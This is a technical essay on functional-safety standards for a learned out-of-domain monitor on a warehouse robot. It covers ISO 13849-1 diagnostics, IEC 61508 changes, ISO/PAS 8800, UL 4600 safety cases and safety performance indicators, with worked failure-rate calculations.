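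The rule does not protect against a missed detection. If a film-wrapped carton scores just under the threshold, the monitor keeps sending permission, as it does for ordinary cartons.

### The test equipment of Category 2

Machinery standards already include the Category 2 circuit, in which separate test equipment checks other equipment. Doug Nix, a machinery safety consultant, notes in slides on the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 that this category requires diagnostic coverage above 60%. According to ISO's 2026 technical report on the PFH calculation, which accompanies that edition, losing the test equipment does not by itself cause the safety function to fail.

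Tests have to be frequent because the channel could fail and then face a demand before the next test. The accident insurers' 2025 guide, published two years after the current edition, still includes the rule of 100 tests per demand. Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues (2020) explain in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* that the 2015 edition also accepted 25 tests per demand if the designer added 10% to the PFH. With one hazardous novelty per shift, the lower rate would allow 19 minutes between tests instead of 4.8. The 2026 technical report gives formulas that use the actual test and demand rates.

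The exception for tests that the demand itself triggers does not help an out-of-domain monitor. Another component would have to recognise the hazardous novelty to start the test, and that component could stop the robot without the monitor.

The cookbook's example is a channel with an MTTF_D of 100 years and a diagnostic coverage of 90%. Its PFH is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ with 100 tests per demand and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 25, both within PL d. An approximate calculation reproduces these figures. Let *λ* be the channel's dangerous failure rate, 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and suppose the test equipment fails at the same rate. Averaged over 20 years of use, the probability that the test equipment has failed is 9.36%.

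| How protection is lost | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cannot find the channel's failure | 0.1*λ* | 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The test equipment had already failed | 0.9 × 0.0936*λ* | 0.96 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One cause disables both | 0.9 × 0.906 × 0.02*λ* | 0.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A demand arrives before the next test | 0.9 × 0.906 × 0.005*λ* | 0.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 2.34 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 25 tests per demand, the chance that a demand arrives first is four times as high, and the total rises to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷.

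About 40% of the total comes from test equipment that had already failed unnoticed. This calculation includes no tests of the test equipment, and the function still reaches PL d. The technical report also leaves out diagnostics on the test equipment, which makes its estimate cautious. Category 2 therefore allows untested test equipment, as long as the designer includes its failures in the calculation.

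### How long a failure can stay hidden

A dormant failure has no effect until a demand occurs. If such failures occur at a rate *λ* and a test every *T* hours finds and removes them, a failure lies hidden for half an interval on average. The monitor is then unavailable for a fraction of the time equal to about

*λT*/2.

With 10⁻⁵ undetected failures per hour, or one in about 11 years, the test interval makes a large difference.

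| Time between tests | Unavailable on average | Per year of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 minutes | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 13 seconds |
| 8 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 21 minutes |
| 1 week | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 hours |
| 1 year | About 4% | 16 days |

These are averages over many robots. With yearly tests, most robots would have a working monitor throughout a given year, while a few would run without one for months. According to the technical report, test intervals longer than a year are not commonly considered acceptable.

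The table also assumes that the test finds every failure. If a replay test every eight hours finds 99% of them, the other 10⁻⁷ failures per hour may stay hidden for the whole 20 years. The average unavailability from these alone is

10⁻⁷ × 175,200/2 = 0.9%,

which is more than 200 times the figure for eight-hourly testing in the table. Repeating the same test more often would not reduce it. A technician could instead hold a film-wrapped carton in front of the camera once a year and confirm that the brakes engage. If this found all the remaining failures, their contribution would fall to about 0.04%.

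### The regress argument

Someone might object that checks on checks never end:

1. Every element on which safety depends needs a check that reveals its failure.
2. Such a check is itself an element on which safety depends.
3. Every check therefore needs another check, without end.

The second premise is only partly true. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* explains that, under the definition in IEC 61508, the failure of a diagnostic is not a dangerous failure of the safety function. The watchdog can be broken for a year without harming anyone, because harm requires the monitor's computer to fail as well.

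Designers still cannot ignore the watchdog's failures, because their safety claims rely heavily on diagnostics. For a part without redundancy, raising the share of failures that are safe or detected from 60% to 99% raises the highest SIL they can claim from none to SIL 3. If the diagnostics then fail silently, the function can fail dangerously up to 99 times more often.

A second layer is therefore worthwhile, but a third usually is not. Suppose that the monitor's computer fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the watchdog fails silently at 10⁻⁷ per hour and a technician tests it every year. The watchdog is then out of action for about 0.04% of the time, and both are out of action together about

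10⁻⁵ × 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour,

or once in 26,000 years, provided that no common cause disables both. This is already far below the upper limit for PL e. Another watchdog would reduce the figure to 2 × 10⁻¹², but it would also add a part that can stop the robot unnecessarily.

The layers also become simpler toward the top, though this depends on the design. A feature network may have ten million weights, while a watchdog is essentially a counter, and an engineer can list the ways a counter can fail. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe a design in which a learned component has authority to take over from conventional control. This can result in a learned monitor watching a conventional monitor that watches a learned sensor. The top layer is then as hard to check as the bottom one, so the regress continues.

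### Diagnostics in the third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires suppliers to state the failure rate of a diagnostic in the safety manual, but Analog Devices found no requirement in Part 2 for a diagnostic on the diagnostic. The 2021 edition of IEC 62061 treats a diagnostic as a separate function. Designers must either give it the same PFH and systematic capability as the safety function or test it every two years, assuming a proof-test interval of ten years.

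The third edition of IEC 61508 will add a clause on diagnostic functions, 7.4.12, according to IEC's list of changes to Part 2. IEC's draft of Part 4 adds the corresponding definitions. Gofore reports that the new edition clarifies how to treat dormant failures in diagnostics, and that people hope this will end the arguments about "diagnostics of diagnostics" that assessors and manufacturers often have.

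Analog Devices' *Are Some Diagnostics Self-checking?* gives figures from the draft. It requires diagnostics to have a systematic capability of their own, and it sets a minimum for the diagnostic safe failure fraction:

DSFF = safe failure rate of the diagnostic / its total failure rate.

The highest value the draft requires is 60% or 90%, depending on the case. A SIL 3 function without redundancy needs 90%. IEC's list of changes does not include these numbers, so the published edition could differ.

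Some diagnostics meet the requirement without any additional equipment. For example, the monitor might check its stored weights with a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the data. If the circuit that calculates the checksum breaks, it has only about one chance in 65,536 of producing the right value, so its failure almost always stops the robot. The circuit that compares the two values could still get stuck on "no fault". If it is a tenth of the size of the other circuit and half its failures lead to a stop, the fraction is

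(10 + 0.5)/11 = 95%,

which is enough even for SIL 3. Analog Devices' own estimate for a similar checksum is above 99%.

Normal operation does not test a watchdog, because a healthy program always resets it before it runs out. To test it, engineers could let it run out at the start of each shift, while the robot is standing still, and confirm that it cuts the power.

As Analog Devices describes it, the draft requires only one extra layer, which matches the arithmetic. The requirement would apply to the watchdog and the replay test on the warehouse robot. It would also apply to the out-of-domain monitor on a machine where the monitor is only a diagnostic for a laser scanner.

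### Why missed novelty is different

With hidden failures of the equipment included, the share of hazardous novelties that get no alarm is approximately

*λT*/2 + *m*,

where *m* is the probability that a working monitor misses one. If *m* is 5% and technicians test the monitor only once a year, the two terms are about equal. With a test every eight hours, the equipment contributes 0.004% and the misses still contribute 5%. Further tests of the equipment can then do almost nothing for the workers.

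The reasons for stopping the regress also fail here. An engineer can detect a stopped computer by knowing only what a running one does, but detecting a novelty that the monitor missed requires recognising that the scene is unfamiliar, which is the monitor's own task. A component that could do this reliably would be no simpler than the monitor, and the designers would use it as the monitor instead.

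A miss combined with a policy error can cause harm without a second equipment failure. The monitor is there to catch policy errors, but they tend to occur in the same scenes as its misses.

Adding more learned detectors helps much less than adding a watchdog. Suppose a second detector catches 60% of the first one's misses, reducing the miss rate from 5% to 2%. A third detector built from the same recordings might catch only a fifth of the rest, because the remaining scenes look most like those recordings, and the miss rate would fall only to 1.6%. In the earlier example, the watchdog reduced the frequency of undetected computer failures by a factor of more than 2,000.

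ISO 13849-1 provides no test for an out-of-domain monitor. Its 2023 edition permits AI in safety-related parts of control systems, but the software clause "does not address additional specific requirements necessary for AI technology". Nix objects that the edition also has no validation requirements for systems that use AI.

### What assurance-case templates ask instead

An assurance case can address doubts that no self-test covers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote their templates at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory. The template for monitors divides the argument into claims that the learned component has the required properties, that guards detect when it approaches or leaves its permitted envelope, and that a recovery action brings it back. Whoever writes the case also has to justify why these claims together make the system safe, and the templates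 leave most of the difficult reasoning to this step.

The template uses several guards in parallel, whereas the regress argument assumes that each monitor is checked by another above it. An environment guard checks the component's inputs, a health guard checks its internal state, and a behaviour guard checks its inputs and outputs against known limits. On the warehouse robot, the novelty score would be an environment guard. A health guard could make small changes to a camera frame and check whether the policy's planned movement changes sharply. A behaviour guard could compare the pull on the gripper with the listed weight of one carton and stop the arm when it starts to drag a second carton.

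Each guard may work where another fails. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warn that a health guard based on small changes is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar surroundings, because a network may give the same wrong answer to many similar unfamiliar pictures. The gripper check does not depend on the camera, so if the novelty score missed the film, the check could still stop the arm, provided the arm could stop before the second carton left the shelf. The check would also record the miss.

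The next step in the templates is to identify "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A defeater may suggest that the claim is false or that the evidence does not support it. Experts at two workshops helped collect the defeaters.

| Reason for doubt | Answer in the templates | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has validated the guard's confidence measure sufficiently | Independent review and analysis | Engineers who did not build the network test the novelty score |
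| The guard does not detect operation outside the envelope | Well-defined operating requirements, testing, operational restrictions | Nobody may stand below a shelf that holds unlisted packaging |
| Known misses undermine confidence in the guard | A better guard or more tests | A dragged carton leads to tests with every type of film on site |
| The guard's behaviour is not fully verifiable because it is learned | A verifiable algorithm, or an argument from reliability instead of correctness | The manufacturer claims a measured miss rate for listed films |
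| The monitor becomes out of date | A separate argument about adaptation and change | Someone reviews the monitor whenever a supplier changes its packaging |

According to the templates, these answers are unlikely to support very strong claims. One example they give of a plausible claim for the technology of the time is that a detector correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in one city, with a confidence of only 60%.

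Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) give more attention to the last row of the table in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They want the assurance case to establish both that a system is trustworthy enough to deploy and that it will remain so as its surroundings change. People should have grounds for confidence in how it will adapt before deployment. For the warehouse, the manufacturer and operator would have to agree in advance who learns about new packaging, how soon someone tests it and who can take the robot out of service. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, adds independent assessors and indicators from the field.

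This approach gives the assessor something to examine that the PFH leaves out, but it depends on somebody raising the right doubt, and a reviewer can overlook string as easily as a designer can. According to the 2021 templates, finding defeaters systematically is still a research problem, and so is calculating how much confidence remains after answering them.

Restrictions on operation depend less on foresight. If a clerk at the loading bay sends every delivery with changed packaging to manual picking, string-tied cartons never reach the robot, even though nobody anticipated them. The clerk might still not notice two cartons joined with clear glue.

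## What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask of runtime monitoring

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, both written mainly for vehicles, require an assurance case, which a machinery rating does not. They require manufacturers to argue that their product is safe, support the argument with evidence and keep checking it after delivery. Neither document assigns a level to a learned component.

### Two documents from outside machinery

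ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on AI in the safety-related functions of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. The third and current edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). Most of the standard's detailed examples involve cars and trucks, but UL's *Intent and key principles* also mentions mining, agricultural and maintenance machines, and small drones. UL 4600 uses the term "safety case" for the assurance case.

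Both documents are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them. The warehouse robot is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 because it is not a road vehicle. It fits UL 4600 better, since it moves without a human operator.

A manufacturer might use both ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 because they address missed detections, which the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) leaves out. As there is no harmonised standard for AI yet, a notified body might accept an argument based on these documents as part of the evidence, but following either one would not give a presumption of conformity.

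### Causes of harm in ISO/PAS 8800

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. An output insufficiency is an inadequate output from a model that is not broken, similar to a performance insufficiency in ISO 21448. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* compares it to a map with a missing road, which is incomplete but not defective. The three causes correspond to the three reasons for a missing alarm on the warehouse robot. The output insufficiency is the case where a film-wrapped carton scores too low.

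ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to cover malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448 to cover insufficiencies. A missed detection is therefore within its scope whether or not it is classed as a failure.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI used as a safety mechanism. ISO relates these uses to levels A1, A2 and C in TR 5469. A learned monitor that detects a hazard, diagnoses another channel or limits demands would therefore need its own safety requirements, training data and tests, just like the policy it monitors. An aid that receives no safety credit would not need them, because it has no safety requirements to meet.

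ISO/PAS 8800 contains few fixed criteria. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance case for each project.

### From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on a model

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by BSI, restates many of the document's binding requirements. The developers derive safety requirements for an AI system roughly as follows:

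1. The vehicle's safety engineers analyse its hazards under other standards and allocate safety requirements to the AI system.
2. The AI developers define the input space, which includes both the operating conditions and the format of the sensor data.
3. They refine the allocated requirements into ones that testers can check on a model. Each must trace back to an allocated requirement or to a possible cause of an insufficiency.
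4. They justify why the refined requirements are enough.
5. They tell the vehicle's engineers which requirements the AI system does not fully meet, and in which parts of the input space.

An out-of-domain monitor is usually added at the last step. The developers of the warehouse policy might report that it drags neighbouring cartons when they are wrapped in film. The robot's engineers could then add a lip to the shelf, keep film out of the building or install a monitor. If they chose a learned monitor, its developers would go through the same steps and report which films it misses. But developers can report only the insufficiencies they know about.

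### BSI's stop-sign detector

In the BSI example, a neural network finds stop signs in pictures from a car's camera. The vehicle's engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then divide this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The example does not give figures, but if the limit were one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the car passed 200 signs in that distance, the permitted probability would be 1 in 200.

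The equivalent calculation for the warehouse monitor would need the number of hazardous novelties per 1,000 hours. Engineers have no source for that number comparable to a map on which they can count stop signs.

The car sees each sign in many frames as it approaches. Taking into account the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance, the engineers set three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
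- Where there is no sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must locate each sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. In that time, a camera taking ten frames a second would record about 58 frames, and the network could miss three of them. Three scattered misses would do no harm, but a network that detected 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none would also average 95%. The requirement on false detections also permits about one every ten seconds on a road with no signs, so the software that decides when to brake has to combine several frames.

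The developers then replace all three requirements with a single one, that the mean average precision be at least 0.90. For one type of sign, the average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detection counts only if the network's box overlaps the true one enough, so the measure also reflects location.

Hawkins warns that developers have to justify why the chosen threshold satisfies the three original requirements. For example, a network that found 90% of the signs without any false reports, and never found the rest, would score exactly 0.90 and pass, despite missing twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

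The data requirements show how quickly test conditions multiply. The example varies rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, each in three or four steps. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The developers must obtain data for every viable combination. If all were viable, one picture of each of the 43 sign types in each combination would require 74,304 pictures. The original collection has about 52,000. The developers add synthetic rain, fog and glare to fill some of the gaps. A similar grid for the warehouse could cover film, lighting and shelf position.

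People outside the development team assemble the verification data, including pictures that combine several difficult conditions. The chosen network's score stays above 0.90 until the synthetic haze reaches half strength.

The example also includes a simple runtime monitor. Before a picture reaches the network, a pre-processing step may reject it because it is too dark or too noisy, or because the camera is damaged. A rejection can trigger a safe state in the vehicle. But none of the requirements specifies how many bad pictures this step must reject or how many good ones it may reject. The haze limit would be an obvious criterion for rejection, although the example does not link the two. If the vehicle's engineers relied on this step to keep the car safe in thick fog, it would be a safety mechanism and would need its own requirements. A robot maker who followed the example closely could likewise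 specify the policy in detail but no miss rate for the monitor.

### Monitors as design measures and in operation

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define measures sufficient to meet the safety requirements and reduce the risk from the remaining errors, and to argue that these measures are effective in combination. The measures can concern the architecture, the development process or both, but the standard does not require them to include an out-of-domain monitor.

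Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 contains examples. In ISO's August 2024 draft, its headings include architectural redundancy, out-of-distribution data, distributional shift and monitoring of a changing environment. The annex is informative, so developers do not have to use it, but a manufacturer that relies on a monitor still has to argue that the monitor works.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one such argument. Its monitor detects failures of an AI component and triggers a transition to a safe state, so the paper classes it as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor's logs of violations support the continuous improvement that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. The paper presents this as a clear and auditable path to certification. The monitor checks formal specifications, so an auditor can trace each alarm to a written rule. The argument would suit the rules that keep the warehouse robot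 in aisles 1 to 6, but a novelty score has no comparable rule behind it.

Monitoring continues throughout the product's life. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists runtime monitoring of the AI's behaviour and performance among the stages of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle. The clause on operation covers technical safety measures, field data, field risk evaluation, retraining, re-approval and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance case. For the warehouse, the manufacturer would have to plan who collects reports of dragged cartons, who decides whether they undermine the assurance case, and who approves a retrained monitor before it goes back into service.

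### ISO 26262 integrity levels and the planned revision

ISO 26262 has its own automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. Engineers choose one based on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether the driver could control the situation, much as machine designers do with the risk graph.

Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must still meet ISO 26262's requirements for random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults, so the computer and the ordinary code around a neural network can have an ASIL. Each project sets its own targets for output insufficiencies. The introduction's list of what the document adds to the older standards does not include a new scale of integrity levels.

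*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this is not the case for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. The criticism also applies to the warehouse robot, because the risk graph would give its designers a performance level for the falling carton but no miss rate for the monitor. They would have to supply the miss rate themselves before they could apply ISO/PAS 8800.

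ISO plans to replace the single document with a series of full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any type of AI. Later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning. The entries for both parts list them as registered projects and carry the date 7 October 2026, so publication is probably some way off. On 16 March 2026, ISO dropped an earlier plan for a second part in the faster PAS format, according to its project entry.

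Two technical reports are also in preparation. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) both give 2 June 2026 as the start of work. The report on metrics might help with thresholds, but a technical report cannot make them binding.

### Leaving the operational domain under UL 4600

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", topics the manufacturer has to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, as saying "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". The standard gives criteria for judging a safety argument and leaves the design to the manufacturer.

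A product does not have to cope with every prompt. Manufacturers may exclude a difficult condition from the operational domain, but they must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that is not meant to drive in snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a journey, so the manufacturer has to show in the assurance case that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and give evidence that such snow is rare enough in that location for the risk from occasional stops to be acceptable.

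This rule matters for an out-of-domain monitor because it prevents a manufacturer from dismissing a hazard by declaring it outside the domain. If the warehouse robot's manual excluded film-wrapped cartons, the manufacturer would have to explain in the assurance case how they are kept away from the robot, how the robot would detect one that arrived anyway, and whether it could stop without dropping anything. If film-wrapped cartons arrived on every tenth pallet, an argument that stops were rare would fail.

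Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, and Fratrik give similar advice in *How many operational design domains, objects, and events?* (2019). The paper's list of system limitations that designers must handle includes a vehicle leaving the conditions for which it was validated, which can happen even when nothing is broken. The paper also argues that when designers remove the human driver, the autonomous system takes over any fault-handling duty that safety standards had assigned to the driver. A person picking cartons would notice if two moved together, so the designers of a robot that replaces that person have to decide what will detect this instead.

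### Learning, faulty monitors and simple checkers

UL 4600 requires no particular technology. *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (UL Solutions, 2023) explains that the safety case must include a credible argument that the product will detect relevant objects with whatever sensors it has. If clear film did not show up in the warehouse camera's pictures, no amount of training would make that argument credible.

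The effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data are also in scope. The manufacturer has to make a safety argument for each software update as well as for the first version. After retraining the policy, the manufacturer therefore has to re-examine the safety case, including the part that depends on how many of the policy's errors the monitor catches.

The scope covers faults in hardware, software and supporting infrastructure, explicitly including data collection functions. The safety case must therefore address both a monitor that has stopped working and a log that has stopped recording. Without the log, the manufacturer might take the absence of reported misses as evidence that the monitor isn't missing anything.

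Engineers often call a complex function the doer and the simpler component that watches it the checker. UL 4600 does not require this design, but its scope allows manufacturers to use different functional safety standards for different subsystems. The warehouse monitor's stop circuit could have a performance level under ISO 13849-1, and tests could support the claims about the policy. Pairing the monitor with the policy does not earn any fixed credit, so the manufacturer would still have to argue that they work together, including that they do not miss the same cartons.

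The safety case would also have to mention the loading-bay clerk who diverts changed packaging, because UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to identify such human contributions. The standard does not cover how to make sure people perform them, so the manufacturer would have to look elsewhere for guidance on training and workload.

### Safety performance indicators

An assurance case depends on assumptions that can become false after delivery. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to watch for this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post by Koopman, explains that the standard's general definition covers any safety-related performance metric, including leading metrics, such as missed pedestrians on a single sensor channel, and lagging metrics, such as collisions.

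The post warns that people may apply such a broad term to ordinary business metrics, like how smoothly a car takes corners. Koopman therefore proposed tying each indicator to a claim in the assurance case and giving it a threshold. If the measured value crosses the threshold, the claim may be false and somebody has to investigate. The third edition added a more precise definition of one preferred form of indicator.

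The warehouse robot might have these indicators, with illustrative thresholds:

| Claim in the assurance case | What the operator counts | When to reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted packaging does not reach the robot | Unlisted cartons found in its racks during weekly checks | More than one in a month |
| The monitor stops the arm before it drags a second carton | Picks in which the gripper's force sensor shows a second carton but the monitor raised no alarm | Six in half a year across 20 robots |
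| Falling cartons do not endanger anyone | Cartons that fall within two metres of a person | Any |

The counts in the first two rows are leading indicators because they can rise before a carton endangers anyone. Picks per hour would not be an SPI, even if the operator monitored it closely.

The threshold of six is based on the event rate claimed in the case. Suppose the case claims that the arm drags a second carton without an alarm at most once in 20,000 operating hours. Twenty robots working 5,000 hours a year each would average at most 2.5 such events per half-year. If the events occur independently, a fleet exactly at the limit would reach six in only about 4% of half-years, so a count of six is good reason to doubt the claim. The count would reach six in about 98% of half-years if the true rate were five times the limit, but in only 38% if it were twice the limit.

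SPIs are therefore much better at exposing large errors in an assurance case than small ones. They are also weak evidence for a very demanding claim. At the upper limit of PL d, the expected number of events for the same fleet in half a year is only 0.05, so a single event would cast doubt on the claim. But even if the true rate were ten times that limit, there would still be a 61% chance of recording no events.

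The gripper's force sensor suits this count because it depends on neither the camera nor the monitor's alarms. If it detected only half of the dragged cartons, the expected count would fall to 1.25 and the operator would need a lower threshold.

The monitor has to stop the arm within a fraction of a second, while an SPI accumulates evidence over months and leads people to revise the assurance case. The link between the two is still poorly developed. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found no published argument pattern that focused on using runtime monitors with assurance cases.

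### The independent assessor

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but that person may work for the manufacturer. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (last updated in 2021, before the standard's third edition) says that experts from the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case, and that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence.

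For the warehouse monitor, such an auditor would probably notice that the manufacturer claims the monitor detects printed film but has tested it only on clear film. The auditor would be less likely to notice that nobody had thought of string, or that the depth sensor and the camera fail on the same cartons. Spotting those gaps requires technical judgement, which in this arrangement comes mainly from people who helped to build the robot.

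UL Solutions calls a trusted, independent third party "a crucial element for safety". It has an interest in saying so because it sells third-party assessments, but the advice is reasonable for a monitor whose developers could easily overlook the same things as the policy's developers.

According to Koopman, the assessment report states how far the safety case conforms to the standard but does not disclose its contents. A warehouse operator could therefore receive a favourable report without learning the monitor's miss rate, and would have to ask for it in the purchase contract.

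### A rating and an argument side by side

The two documents differ from each other less than they do from a performance level.

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | Performance level under ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be argued | The AI system meets its safety requirements, and its remaining errors pose no unreasonable risk | The whole product is acceptably safe, even when it meets excluded conditions | The stop function achieves the required level |
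| What evidence counts | Data sets, tests, safety analyses and field data | Any credible combination of analysis, simulation, tests and field data | Circuit structure, component failure data, diagnostic coverage, development measures and validation |
| Who checks the monitor | The developers; in BSI's example, people outside the team prepare the verification data | The developers, and an independent assessor who may be an employee | The manufacturer, or a notified body where the law requires one |
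| Whether a number is required | Every test needs pass/fail criteria, which the project sets | No fixed value; the manufacturer sets thresholds for its SPIs | Yes, a PFH within the band for the level, calculated from hardware failures |

A manufacturer can use more than one column. UL 4600 is meant as an umbrella for other standards, so a performance level for the stop circuit can be one piece of evidence in the assurance case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with another vehicle document, ISO 5083, in the same way.

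### The case for an argument instead of a level

An argument can cover the things that decide whether a worker gets hurt. Suppose that one hazardous novelty arrives at the warehouse per eight-hour shift. The clerk diverts 95% of them, the monitor misses 5% of those that reach the robot, and the policy mishandles one in ten of those it misses. If each figure holds for the cartons that remain after the step before, the rate of dangerous misses is

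0.125 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one in 32,000 hours. A performance level calculated from the hardware contains none of these four figures. An assurance case can state all of them, give the evidence for each and admit which are guesses. It can also limit the claim to the types of film tested, and SPIs can show when one of the figures is no longer true.

A level also suits equipment that a manufacturer sells for many machines, such as a light curtain, which detects an arm equally well in any factory. A learned monitor's miss rate depends on the site, the policy and the packaging, so no single rating could be right for every warehouse. The operator and manufacturer can instead adapt an argument to each warehouse.

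### Acceptance without a threshold

The objection is that such an argument is too easy to accept. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that publishes UL 4600, confirms that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable levels of risk. An auditor could find the warehouse case complete and well supported whether the rate was one dangerous miss in 32,000 hours or one in 320 hours, because the standard sets no maximum rate that would justify rejecting the second.

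The manufacturer also chooses the claims, the thresholds and possibly the assessor. It usually submits the case when the robot is nearly finished and a rejection would be expensive, so adjusting the claim may be easier than changing the robot.

ISO/PAS 8800 allows some adjustment of an AI system's requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, in a case study on estimating a battery's charge, that developers may have to change requirements the system cannot meet and then work out the consequences with the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle. If the warehouse monitor misses 5% of film-wrapped cartons instead of the intended 1%, the designers can relax its requirement and add a lip to the shelf. This is sound as long as the risk from the whole robot stays within a fixed limit, because without such a limit the designers could relax the requirement without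 adding the lip.

An assurance case can include a number chosen carefully for each hazard. Defenders of assurance cases would be right to reply that a number gives no protection if it measures the wrong thing, and the PFH does not count missed detections. A single miss rate for all monitors would also be too strict for a robot that handles foam blocks and too lenient for one that carries soup.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, propose putting a calculated probability at the core of the assurance case. In their example, an unmanned aircraft taxis along a runway using a neural network, which uses camera pictures to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A statistical model combines these estimates with the aircraft's earlier positions to calculate the probability that the true distance is less than two metres. The model includes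 an out-of-distribution monitor, and when the monitor flags a picture, the model no longer relies on that picture to locate the aircraft. The probability can support a claim before operation, and a control system could also use it to intervene during a run.

The probability still needs a sensible limit. The model divides the possible positions into nine ranges, seven of which are within two metres of the centreline. When its inputs are unlike the data used to build it, the model spreads the probability evenly over the nine ranges, so the calculated probability of being within two metres is 7/9, or 78%, even though the model cannot locate the aircraft. A limit of 75% would therefore never trigger an intervention in that situation.

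The objection therefore holds only against assurance cases whose limit the manufacturer can choose after seeing the results. The designer of the warehouse robot can take the limit from the risk graph, which sets a required level before anyone trains a monitor. If that level were PL d and the designer also applied its upper limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour to missed detections, the case with the clerk would fail by a factor of 31. The manufacturer would then have to change the shelf, the packaging or the robot, however well it had written the argument.
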